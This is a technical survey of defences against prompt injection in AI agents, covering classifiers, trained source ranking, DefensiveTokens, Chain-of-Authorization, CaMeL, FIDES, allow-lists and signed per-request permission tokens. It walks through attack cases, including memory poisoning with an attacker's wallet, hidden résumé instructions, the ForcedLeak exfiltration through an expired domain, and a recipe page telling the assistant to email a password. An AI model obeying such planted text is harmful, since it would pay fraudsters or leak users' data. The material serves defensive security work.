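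A classifier of this kind can decide whether a passage looks like an attack without any information about the user's permissions or task, so it misses unauthorized requests in ordinary language. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a documented case in which a shop's chatbot looked up orders by number. An outsider asked it for the contact details on an order, and it gave him another customer's email address. The same question would have been proper from the customer who placed the order, so the chatbot needed to check who was asking, which it could not do by analysing the wording.

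False information is also hard to filter out. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed a scenario in which a malicious website stores a sentence in an assistant's long-term memory. The sentence identifies the attacker's wallet as the institution's verified wallet for payments. When the user asks for payment details weeks later, the assistant retrieves the sentence. It contains no instruction, so a filter that checks for instructions is unlikely to remove it.

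A filter can also wrongly remove instructions that the assistant needs. Suppose the heating engineer sends a link instead of an attachment, and the page displays "Log in first to view your invoice." This instruction comes from outside content, but the assistant has to follow it to complete the task. A strict classifier removes the sentence, and the assistant reports that it cannot find an invoice. A lenient one keeps it, but would also keep the same sentence on a fraudulent page that collects passwords. The right decision depends on whether the page belongs to the engineer's company, whether the user has an account there, and whether her request covers the use of her password, none of which the classifier can determine from the sentence itself.

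Harmless instructions are far more common than attacks. They include the commands in installation guides, the directions on forms and the date formats suggested in error messages. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 passages, of which 10 contain an attack. A classifier that detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages will flag 9 attacks and about 100 harmless passages, so more than nine in ten of its warnings will be false. The developer can raise the threshold to reduce false warnings, but the classifier will then miss more attacks.

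Good test results may not carry over to new attacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Attention Tracker, a detector that perfectly separated attacks from harmless text on standard test sets. It missed 69% of attacks on another set, and an attack that used only separator tokens got past it every time.

If the application stops the task whenever the classifier finds an attack, an attacker can also disable part of the service without gaining any access. For example, he can put an obvious injection in a concert review, and the assistant will refuse to answer questions about that concert.

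### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers can also train the assistant's own model to resist prompt injection. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) start from the comparison with SQL injection and try to give the model separate inputs for instructions and data. The application supplies the two separately, and ordinary software joins them with reserved separators after removing any imitations from the data. Removing the imitations prevents an attack in which the data contains a fake answer followed by what looks like the start of a new request.

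The second part is training on a mix of normal examples and examples with an additional instruction in the data. The model learns to carry out the instruction in the prompt and ignore the one in the data. In tests on Llama and Mistral models, every handwritten attack succeeded in less than 2% of cases, with little or no loss of quality in ordinary answers. Automated attacks on the Llama model did better. The success rate of one that uses another language model to compose the injected text fell from 97% to 9%, but one that uses the model's gradients to choose the wording still succeeded in 58% of cases. The separators are therefore only partly like parameterised queries, because code guarantees that the data contains no genuine separator, but only training makes the model ignore instructions in the data.

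The instruction hierarchy extends this idea to more than two sources. The developer's system message has the highest priority, followed by the user's message and then tool outputs, and the model learns to obey the higher source when two conflict. OpenAI used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which known attacks on that model succeeded in 68% of cases on one test set and 75% on another. SecAlign, a successor to StruQ, also trains the model on data with injected instructions. In the same study, optimized attacks succeeded against StruQ almost every time on one test set, and against SecAlign in 88% of cases.

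Even if training worked perfectly and the model never obeyed a lower-ranked source over a higher one, it would still have no basis for many authorization decisions, because the ranking only settles conflicts between sources. A user who writes "pay the bill in the attached invoice" hasn't specified an account number, so a fraudulent number in the invoice doesn't conflict with her instruction.

A strict ranking can also block instructions that the user wants followed. In the Slack example, Alice wanted her assistant to follow the details in Bob's email for one part of her task. A model that has learned to ignore every instruction in data would also ignore Bob's. Whether it should follow them depends on what Alice asked for, but "tool output" has the same rank for every task.

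The ranks also apply to channels rather than people, so anyone who types into the chat gets the user's priority, including a thief with the user's unlocked phone. A rank doesn't include the account's payment limit or earlier payments either. The text could include these facts, but the model would then have to find them and apply them correctly.

### DefensiveTokens

StruQ, SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy change the model itself, so every developer who uses the trained model gets the same resistance and the same side effects. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to let each developer choose. It adds five new tokens to the model's vocabulary. Like any other token, each enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers. The model provider trains only these five vectors, about 20,000 numbers in total,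 on examples like those for StruQ, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

A developer who wants protection places the five tokens before the rest of the input. Without them, the model works exactly as it did before. For example, the payment assistant could use them when reading an invoice from a stranger and omit them when helping the user write a birthday card.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the tokens on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On their largest test set, with more than 31,000 items, handwritten attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time on average with the tokens. This was about as good as training the whole model, while three alternatives that also left the model unchanged had rates above 11%. On a test with tool calls, the tokens reduced attack success by a factor of five. They were much weaker against optimized attacks, reducing the success rate from 95.2%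 to 48.8%.

A developer can switch the tokens on for a single call to the model, but this only controls how strongly the model resists instructions in data and does not authorize individual requests. The same five vectors serve every user and every task, and they contain no information about who may pay whom. If the model still produces a wrong payment, the tokens do not stop the software from carrying it out. The developer also has to decide when to use them, and a call that she wrongly considers safe runs without protection.

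These tests also warrant caution because an attack counted as successful only if the model responded to an injected instruction. A payment on a forged invoice that contained no such instruction would not count.

### Chain-of-Authorization

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, come closer to a real permission check because they give the model information about the user's rights. The application attaches permission labels to the user, the available tools and any documents it retrieves, and includes these labels in the model's input. Before the model answers or calls a tool, it has to write out which labels the request needs, which labels the user has, and whether they match. The rule is

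allow if C_req ⊆ C_user,

where C_req is the set of labels that the request needs and C_user is the set that the user holds. The symbol ⊆ means that every label in the first set is also in the second. A user with permission to read account data but not to make payments could see her balance, but the model should refuse to transfer money for her.

Li and colleagues trained three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on examples in which the user had the right labels, the wrong ones or none. On a set of phone tasks, the models were right in about 95% of authorized cases, almost the same as after ordinary training without permissions. When the labels didn't match, the models refused nearly every time.

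They also held up well under attack. With mismatched labels, no type of attack succeeded in more than 0.27% of cases. The smallest model was less reliable with users who had no labels, and one type of attack succeeded against it in 9.12% of those cases. However, all these attacks came from users trying to get answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues did not attack the tool tasks, so their results provide little evidence about attacks such as an instruction hidden in an invoice.

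The labels are also very broad. Those for the phone tasks distinguish between system functions, information and communication, and between reading and writing. Permission to write in the communication category therefore allows sending any message to anyone, much like the OAuth permission to send email.

The more basic problem is that the model both makes the decision and carries it out. It writes that the labels match and then produces the tool call, and no outside software checks either step. When Li and colleagues inserted false statements into the model's written reasoning, such as a claim that an authorized user lacked permission, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. They take this as evidence that the reasoning controls the answer. If it does, a false statement that the labels match might also lead the model to take an action it should refuse. The results they describe cover only the change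 from permission to refusal, whereas an attacker would want the reverse.

For tool calls, a simpler option is a line of ordinary code that compares the labels the tool requires with the labels the user has, once the application knows both. A model is more useful for questions whose required label is not known in advance, because the topic has to be identified first.

### What repeated attempts reveal

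Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a test of repeated prompt injection attempts. The security company Gray Swan tested the model with attacks from a public competition, selecting ones that had worked against several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time within one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63.0% within 100.

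If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, as in the earlier example of the 25 invoices, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ,

which is about 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. The reported figures are lower, so the attempts were not independent with equal chances. The most likely reason is that some test cases are much harder to attack than others. As an illustration, suppose that 37% of cases resist every attempt and that each attempt on the others has a chance of about 7.5%.

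| Attempts | Reported | Same 4.7% chance for every attempt | 63% of cases vulnerable, about 7.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The last column fits the reported figures closely, although other mixtures of easy and hard cases would too. If cases do differ in this way, a developer cannot tell from the 4.7% average how vulnerable her own application is. An attacker could send invoices to the payment assistant for months without success if it is among the cases that resist, but would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts if it is among the vulnerable ones.

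The setting also makes a large difference. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the three figures to programming tests with Shade, an automated attacker that adapts to the model. But the system card reports much lower rates for those tests with the model's extended reasoning on, 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200. VentureBeat reports an even wider gap for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a programming setting, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

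More recent system cards report much lower figures. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The difference between this 2.0% and the earlier 63.0% doesn't measure how much the risk has fallen, because the figures come from different benchmarks. Anthropic retired the old benchmark because its models were scoring close to the maximum, and the new one has different scenarios, different attacks and at most 15 attempts instead of 100.

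Comparisons within the new benchmark are more informative. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was 5.5% within 15 attempts, so Opus 5 clearly improves on it. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15. Comparisons between companies are less exact because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

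TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own figures from an August 2026 update, in which about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The second figure is close to the 3.1% in Anthropic's card, but the attacks and scenarios differ, so the similarity doesn't confirm either result. OpenAI's figures do suggest that text from outside sources is still harder to defend against than text from the user.

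Many tasks can also be vulnerable even when few attempts succeed. In the programming tests of Opus 5 with extended reasoning, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker made 200 attempts per scenario and succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The probes reduced this to 4. The test was demanding because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios, but it had practised against earlier models, so attacks developed against Opus 5 itself might do better.

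Anthropic got its strongest results by combining defences. In tests of web browsing, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards in 11 of 129 scenarios. None succeeded when Anthropic added both the probes and a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. The second classifier checks proposed actions, as an authorization system would, but it still relies on a model's judgement. Since Anthropic tested the two together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

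### Why developers still use these defences

Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve published defences of this general kind. The original papers reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences, but attackers in the study overcame most of them by adapting to each one.

This is strong evidence against relying on such a defence alone, but the defences still have some use. Many attackers reuse known text and never see the system they are attacking. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact task, and that repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. Simple measures can work well against less determined attackers. In the ticketing test, adding a few lines to the prompt reduced successful direct attacks from 143 out of 280 to zero.

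Improving a filter can also help considerably. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker who combined known techniques. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Narisetty and colleagues, who favour enforcement outside the model, accept that these defences are useful as one layer among several. When fewer injections succeed, the other layers have fewer wrong tool calls to catch.

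Some attacks also involve no tool call that an authorization check could refuse. Chen, Piet and colleagues give the example of an employer who uses a language model to rate job applications from 1 to 10. One applicant's résumé contains a hidden instruction to print 10. The model has permission to read the résumé and return a rating, so an authorization check would let the wrong rating through, but a filter or a well-trained model might prevent it.

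## Fixed tool permissions and fixed plans

A developer can also use ordinary code to restrict which actions the model's output can trigger, and fix those restrictions before the assistant reads any outside text. They range from a simple list of permitted tools to a complete program for the task, which the assistant must follow. Injected text cannot change either one, but both are based only on what was known before the task began.

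### Allow-lists and shared accounts

An allow-list names the tools, web addresses or recipients that an application may use, and the software blocks everything else. The list is usually the same for every user. Many applications also use a single service account to log in to their databases and other services, whoever the user is.

Suppose a company's assistant looks up personnel records through such an account, and an administrator and then a guest ask it for the salary list. The personnel system receives the same query from the same account both times, so it has to answer both or neither. The application can identify the logged-in user, but the personnel system can't unless the developer passes that identity on. Surapani and colleagues note that an operator may give an assistant tools that some of its users have no right to use. They also cite research finding that servers for the Model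 Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, often run with broad access to their host machines.

Giving each user separate credentials solves part of the problem, since the personnel system can then reject the guest's queries. But the confused deputy problem remains, because a query caused by text hidden in a document arrives with the administrator's valid credentials.

### A read-only database connection

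An early study of chatbots with database access shows how far a restricted account can help. For *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2025, first released in 2023), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues built a job advertisement website with a chatbot that turned each question into a database query, ran it and wrote an answer from the result. The main model was GPT-3.5, so the attack success rates are of historical interest, but developers still have to decide which permissions to give a chatbot's database account.

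Pedro and colleagues tested a chatbot whose database connection could read and change every table. With the standard prompt of LangChain, the software library they used, a user could delete the table of users just by asking. They then added a rule to the prompt that a query may return only the logged-in user's data. The chatbot did not reveal user 2's email address when user 1 asked for it directly, but it did when user 1 claimed to be user 2 and asked for "my email address".

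An obvious remedy is a read-only database connection. The database enforces this restriction, so no prompt can get around it. Pedro and colleagues tested this and other defences on an online bookshop. The results for three of them are below.

| Attack | Read-only connection | Query rewriting | Second model as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user deletes or changes data | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
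| Planted text changes another user's email address | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| The user reads another user's data | Not stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Planted text falsifies an answer | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |

The read-only connection stopped every attempt to change data. It did not stop one user from reading another's records, because the database permissions applied to whole tables. It also could not prevent false answers, because the job site's chatbot needed permission to read advertisements, and an attacker could put an instruction in one for the chatbot to report that there were no job postings.

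Query rewriting addresses the theft of other users' records. Before the database runs a query, ordinary code replaces the table of users with only the logged-in user's rows. If user 5 asks for everybody's email address, he receives only his own. The developer writes this rule once, but the code takes the user's ID from the login each time, so the model cannot change it. The rewriting took about 2 milliseconds per query, so in this case a check specific to the user also added little delay.

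The read-only connection also blocks legitimate changes. A customer cannot have the chatbot correct her own phone number, although she has every right to change it.

### An allow-list with an expired domain

The facts an allow-list relies on can change after it is written. The security company Noma Security discovered ForcedLeak, a weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI assistants that work with customer records. The weakness became public in September 2025.

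The attack used Web-to-Lead, a feature that lets companies collect enquiries from potential customers through a form on their website. Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, describes how an attacker could submit a form containing instructions, which the assistant would follow when an employee later asked about the enquiry. The assistant would look up the email addresses of the company's leads and add an image to its answer, with those email addresses in the image's URL. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it would send the email addresses to the server at that URL.

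Salesforce had an allow-list against this, a Content Security Policy that sets which domains the browser may load images from. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma's researchers registered it. The browser applied the unchanged list correctly, so it allowed images from a domain the researchers now owned.

Noma reported the weakness on 28 July and Salesforce introduced a fix on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce regained control of the domain and began blocking its assistants from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list (The Hacker News, 2025).

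The fix is therefore another allow-list, which Salesforce also has to keep current. Even a current list checks only where the data goes. An employee who asks about one enquiry hasn't asked the assistant to send other leads' email addresses anywhere. A check against her request could have blocked the transfer no matter who owned the domain.

### Choosing the tools once for each task

Tool Filter, a defence that accompanies the AgentDojo test set, restricts which tools the assistant can use for each task. Before the assistant reads any outside data, a language model reads the user's request and selects, from the full list, the tools it predicts the task will need. The software withholds the others until the task is over. If the user asks for a summary of her inbox, the assistant gets the tool for reading email but not the one for payments, and no email it reads can restore access to the payment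 tool.

This is enough to distinguish the customer who wants the heating engineer's bill paid from the one who only wants a summary. But once the assistant has the payment tool, an injected instruction can make it pay any amount to any account.

It may also be impossible to tell from the request which tools the task needs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app". The right tools depend on what the list contains. A filter that keeps nearly every tool gives little protection, and one that guesses may leave out a tool the user needs.

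### CaMeL: two models and a fixed program

A more precise defence restricts the tool calls and the data passed between them. In the basic design, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the tool calls from the user's request and never receives outside content. A quarantined model processes that content but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers and passes them to tools without exposing them to the privileged model.

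CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, adds a fixed program and a set of labels to this design. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an assistant that messages Bob about a 3pm meeting and takes his email address from messages in a chat channel. The process has five steps.

1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. The program reads the channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the message to that address.
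2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tool that reads the channel.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an answer in the form the program specifies, here an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches two labels to each value, one for its sources and one for the people who may read it. Bob's address inherits the labels of the channel messages.
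5. Before the interpreter sends the message, a policy checks the call. The policy is a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns either permission or a refusal with a reason.

Suppose an attacker writes in the channel that the assistant should remove all users. This may influence the quarantined model's output, but that model can only supply a value, and no line of the program removes users. If the attacker instead posts their own email address as Bob's new one, the program runs exactly as planned and sends the message to the attacker.

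The labels and policies are meant to prevent this. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources blocks the call because the address came from the channel. But, like CaMeL's payment rule, it also blocks the call when the address is genuine and the user told the assistant to look for it in the channel.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses the two-model design with and without labels. Injected text cannot add a tool call in either version, but without labels it can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that the program then sends. With labels like CaMeL's, the same program keeps the notes secret from the recipient whatever the quarantined model does.

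### FIDES: labels without a complete program

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, also keeps untrusted data away from the planning model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore treats both systems as versions of the dual-model design. But FIDES's planner chooses one tool call at a time as results come in, rather than writing the whole program in advance.

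Each piece of data has an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Anything that the assistant derives from untrusted data is untrusted as well. If it combines two documents x and y, the permitted readers of the result are

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

that is, the people who may read both. If Ann and Ben may read one report and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of the two.

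Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. Under the integrity policy, the assistant may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to act and all the arguments come from trusted data. Under the confidentiality policy, it may send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The confidentiality policy alone would not stop an injected instruction from triggering an email, but it would limit what the email could reveal and to whom. A developer can refine the integrity policy, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient while letting the text of a message come from a web search.

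With these labels, FIDES would have to block all further consequential actions once the planner had read a stranger's email, because the email may have influenced everything the planner writes afterwards. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If the user wants her three latest emails sent to a colleague on Slack, the planner can pass the variable to the messaging tool without reading the emails. In Willison's original design, the planner never sees outside content, but FIDES hides a result only if it would make the conversation's label more restrictive, so the planner can still use trusted results directly.

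When the planner needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask a quarantined model a question and specify the type of answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit of information, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which is too little to contain an injected instruction if n is small. A developer may therefore let such an answer influence a consequential action. However, an attacker who can manipulate the answer can still influence that action, however short the answer is. If the assistant asks whether an invoice is correct and pays when the answer is yes, an attacker can get a fraudulent invoice paid by making the quarantined model answer yes.

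### Security, completed tasks and cost

Narisetty and colleagues cite results CaMeL's designers reported on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3 model. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and no attack of the kind it is meant to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended assistant.

Nikolaou and colleagues later ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and without any attacks. They ran the same tasks with CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL, which checks the program before it starts.

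| Part of AgentDojo | Tasks | Completed by CaMeL | Blocked by both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Workspace | 40 | 28 | 5 |
| Total | 97 | 49 | 17 |

Since there were no attacks, all 17 blocked tasks count as over-blocking. This affected 18% of all tasks and more than a third of the banking tasks. CaMeL probably blocked a few more on its own, because it also checks at each call who may read the data.

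In another 22 tasks, the program ran under both systems but didn't do what the user wanted. Nikolaou and colleagues expect a stronger planning model to reduce these failures, so the choice of planner may explain much of the difference from the 77% with o3. A stronger planner may help less with the blocked tasks. If a policy forbids untrusted payees and the payee's account number comes from an invoice, even a perfect program will break the policy. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such an action, but the outcome then depends on the user's judgement.

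With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under policy enforcement, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Because the basic planner was restricted too, these gains show the benefit of hiding data in variables, not an advantage over an unrestricted assistant. When Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner and attacks succeeded against both, so hiding the data was not enough to prevent attacks without the policies.

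Narisetty and colleagues point out that these results come from a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who knew the policies could look for a harmful action they allow, such as the inflated repayment to Joe under CaMeL's payment rule. Neither AgentDojo result measures how often such an attacker would succeed.

### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's strongest guarantee is about the sequence of tool calls. Text that the assistant reads during the task cannot add a call that isn't in the program, even if that text completely controls the quarantined model. The protection of the calls' arguments is only as good as the developer's policies and the labels those policies rely on.

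The guarantee also depends on the user's message being trustworthy. If a thief types a request on the owner's unlocked phone, the privileged model writes a program for the thief. An honest user can cause a similar problem by pasting a stranger's text into her message, because the system then labels that text as her own. Tools must also label their results correctly. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version of FIDES treats data with no label as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label removes the protection without warning.

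CaMeL's scope explicitly excludes harm that involves only text, such as the manipulated job rating in the earlier example or a false summary that the user then acts on.

Information can also leak through the assistant's behaviour. Suppose a program reads a confidential email and fetches a certain web page only if the email announces a merger. The request contains nothing secret, but the website's owner can infer the merger from the visit. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two similar leaks in CaMeL itself, one of which uses an error that the attacker provokes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that refusals can leak information too. An attacker who can see the arguments of a blocked call may learn private data from them, but the name of the blocked tool alone reveals nothing harmful.

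FIDES has a similar limit, which Costa and colleagues deliberately accept. It controls direct data flows but not what an observer can infer from the order of tool calls. To prevent such inferences, it would more or less have to forbid any action visible to outsiders after the assistant had read something confidential. For example, an assistant that had opened a private calendar could no longer send an invitation.

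### When the plan no longer fits

Costa and colleagues define the tasks for which a single sequence of calls is enough. Let D be the set of situations in which the assistant might find itself, such as all possible contents of an inbox, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task in situation d. The task is data independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

which means that at least one sequence of actions works in every situation. Forwarding the three latest emails is data independent, because the same two calls work whatever the emails contain. Completing today's to-do list is not, since different lists require different actions.

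Many tasks seem to be data independent until something goes wrong. Xiang and colleagues describe an assistant that has to "pull last week's sales from the billing API and plot the trend". The plan calls a web address that the provider has replaced. An assistant that could change its plan would find the new address in the documentation and use it, but one with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call or give up.

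A program can contain branches for errors that its author foresees, such as a retired address. Debugging is harder to cover this way because each step depends on what the last one revealed, as in the crash log example, so nobody could list all the necessary branches in advance. Branches also give an attacker some influence, because outside data determines which one the program takes. Even if every branch is legitimate for some version of the task, the attacker can still select the wrong one.

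Sometimes the steps for a task are in untrusted text, as when a user asks an assistant to install a program by following a guide on a website. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) concludes that the dual-model design cannot solve such tasks. The privileged model has to read the guide to learn the steps, but it is then no longer isolated from outside text.

Somebody also has to write the policies. For the four simulated workplaces in AgentDojo, Nikolaou and colleagues compared their system with 28 CaMeL policies for tools that change something and with the labelling rules for 46 functions that don't. The labels can depend on details within a single result. In a calendar entry, for example, the description is trustworthy only if the user wrote it, and the people invited determine who may read it. A company could reuse this work for every employee with the same tools, so the effort may be worthwhile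 for a stable set of applications, but it would be harder to justify for an assistant that gets new tools every week.

### Checking and changing the plan

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, can correct some faults in a program before the assistant calls any tool. It translates the program into a model of all the paths the program could take, and a verification tool searches this model for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, the privileged model receives a description of that path and rewrites the program. This repeats until the program passes or reaches the repair limit.

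The rules can cover the whole task, whereas a CaMeL policy decides on one call at a time. For example, an assistant for a team that responds to cyberattacks may disconnect a computer from the network only after a human approves, and it must eventually resolve or escalate every incident it opens. A policy on individual calls cannot easily express the second requirement, because the assistant violates it by failing to make a call.

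In a test with seven unsafe plans, CaMeLoT detected all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL detected one. This is weak evidence of how often such faults occur, because Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. In another test, a model wrote the plans from users' requests. One user suspected that a computer was compromised and wrote, "We're short on time, so skip the approval." CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan. The instruction came from the user herself, so a defence against indirect injection would not be expected to stop it. The approval rule applied to her too, which is an advantage of a fixed policy for safety rules of this kind.

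CaMeLoT repairs the program before it runs, so it cannot respond to an error that appears afterwards. A planner that chooses one call at a time, as in FIDES, can adapt more. In the billing example, it could learn from a numerical error code that the old address no longer works. But the new address is in the documentation, and if the documentation counts as untrusted, the planner can no longer take consequential actions after reading it. This may not matter for a sales chart, provided the developer has classified reading the billing data as harmless. An assistant repairing a crashing service, however, could read the error log but would then be unable to change the code.

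*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends a more flexible arrangement, in which a model reviews the plan after every step and may continue, write a new plan or declare the task finished. This would deal with the retired address. But if the reviewing model reads the error page or the documentation directly, whoever wrote that text can influence the new plan, which the fixed plan was designed to prevent.

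Xiang and colleagues accept this risk in exchange for a useful general assistant and consider controlling such changes the main unsolved problem. In their example, the assistant proposes to replace the old billing address with a new one. A simple program can confirm that only the address has changed, but it cannot easily determine whether the new address provides the sales figures the user asked for or introduces a source she never meant the assistant to use.

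## Signed permissions attached to each request

A plan or list of tools fixed before a task begins cannot reflect later changes in the user's situation, such as someone else picking up her phone. An application can instead attach a permission to each message, so the same person can have different permissions at different times. Software outside the model then checks every tool call against the permission that came with the message.

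### Encrypted Prompt

Chan's Encrypted Prompt, from March 2025, works in five steps.

1. The user writes a message on her phone. An application there sets her current permissions from facts such as whether she has entered her password in the last five minutes, which account she is using and where she is.
2. The application adds a block to the message, with a marker at each end. The block contains the permissions and a public key.
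3. The server finds the block before the model processes the message. It uses the permissions to look up a private key, and checks whether the two keys match.
4. The model processes the message and proposes tool calls.
5. The server runs a call if the permissions cover it. Otherwise it refuses or asks the user for further verification.

The permissions can take three forms. The first is a level, which is a single number. For example, level 1 could allow every call that reads data and level 2 every call that changes it. The second is a list of yes/no values, one for each tool. The third is a graph that specifies which tools the assistant may use one after another.

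These forms differ in precision. With ten tools, three levels can express only three sets of permissions, while a yes/no list can express 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A list could let the assistant make payments but not delete emails, whereas level 2 in the example allows both. A graph could let the assistant fetch a web page or send an email, but not send an email after fetching a page. As Chan describes them, none of the three restricts a call's arguments, such as the payee or the amount.

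In one of Chan's examples, an adversarial prompt leads the model to propose deleting emails. The server blocks the call because the user's permission level is too low, but it would still let the assistant find a photo. In another, the user asks for a chicken sandwich recipe from a cooking website, and the page contains an instruction to email her password to an attacker. The server allows the page to be fetched, which requires only a low level, but refuses to send the email, which requires a higher one.

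The second refusal depends on the user's level being low at that moment. If she had just entered her password to send a colleague a file, the same level would probably have covered the attacker's email too. A recent password helps confirm who is holding the phone, which protects against a thief, but it is poor evidence of what the owner has asked for. Chan allows the permissions to change with each message but doesn't explain how software would work out the right ones from the message's text.

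Chan reports no experiment in the paper or its two appendices. One appendix gives background on public-key cryptography, and the other describes a version without keys for models that run on the user's own device. The claim that only permitted actions can run therefore depends entirely on the design, including its cryptography.

### Why an attached public key is not enough

Public-key cryptography uses a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner can give to anyone. In Encrypted Prompt, the match between the two keys is supposed to show that nobody has changed the permissions.

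An attacker who intercepts a level 1 message can change the level to 2 and replace the attached key with the public key for level 2. The server looks up the private key for level 2, finds that the keys match and accepts the message. Chan's appendix describes public keys as "shared openly", so the attacker can easily get the one he needs. If the developer kept these keys secret, each would work like a password, and anyone who had seen a level 2 message could copy its key into another message.

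The name "Encrypted Prompt" is also a little misleading. Encryption hides information, but it does no harm here if others can read the permission, as long as they cannot change it unnoticed. A digital signature provides this protection. The issuer computes

s = Sign(private key, m),

where m is the full text of the permission, and the server runs Verify(public key, m, s). If anyone changes a single character of m, the verification fails, and nobody can feasibly compute a new valid s without the private key. The server must already know which public key belongs to the issuer. If it accepted whatever key came with the message, an attacker could sign a permission of his own and attach the matching public key.

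A message authentication code does the same job with one secret key, which the issuer and the checker share. This is enough when one company runs both. A signature is better when, for example, a bank checks permissions that another company issues, because with a shared key the bank could also create permissions itself.

Chan suggests five cryptographic methods. RSA, DSA and ECDSA can produce signatures, so a developer could repair the design by signing the permissions with one of them. The other two, DH and ECDH, only let two parties agree on a shared secret, which they would then have to use in a message authentication code.

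The permission doesn't need to be in the prompt either. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a system that puts an authenticated token (a small data record that carries a permission) in the model's instructions and tells the model that high-risk calls require it. The paper treats this instruction as advice the model may ignore, so separate software checks the token before a tool runs. Chan's server also does its check outside the model. But injected text may get the model to reveal a token that is in the prompt, so sending the token separately is safer.

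### A token for the invoice

Suppose the user asks her assistant at 10:00 to pay the heating engineer's invoice for €480. His account number is on file from an earlier bill. Software outside the model issues a signed token with these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User | The account holder |
| Action | Make one payment |
| Payee | The engineer's account number on file |
| Maximum amount | €480 |
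| Request identifier | A random number that belongs only to this request |
| Expiry | 10:05 |

When the model proposes the payment, the enforcement point verifies the token's signature. It then compares the time, user, action, payee and amount with the token, and checks that the request identifier is not on the list of those already used. If every check passes, it adds the identifier to the list and sends the payment order to the bank.

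| Attempt | Signature | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker changes the payee in the token | Invalid | The signature doesn't match the new text |
| Injected text makes the model propose another payee, with the genuine token | Valid | The payee in the call differs from the one in the token |
| The model misreads the amount as €4,800 | Valid | The amount is above the maximum |
| Somebody sends the token again at 10:03, after the payment | Valid | The identifier is on the list |
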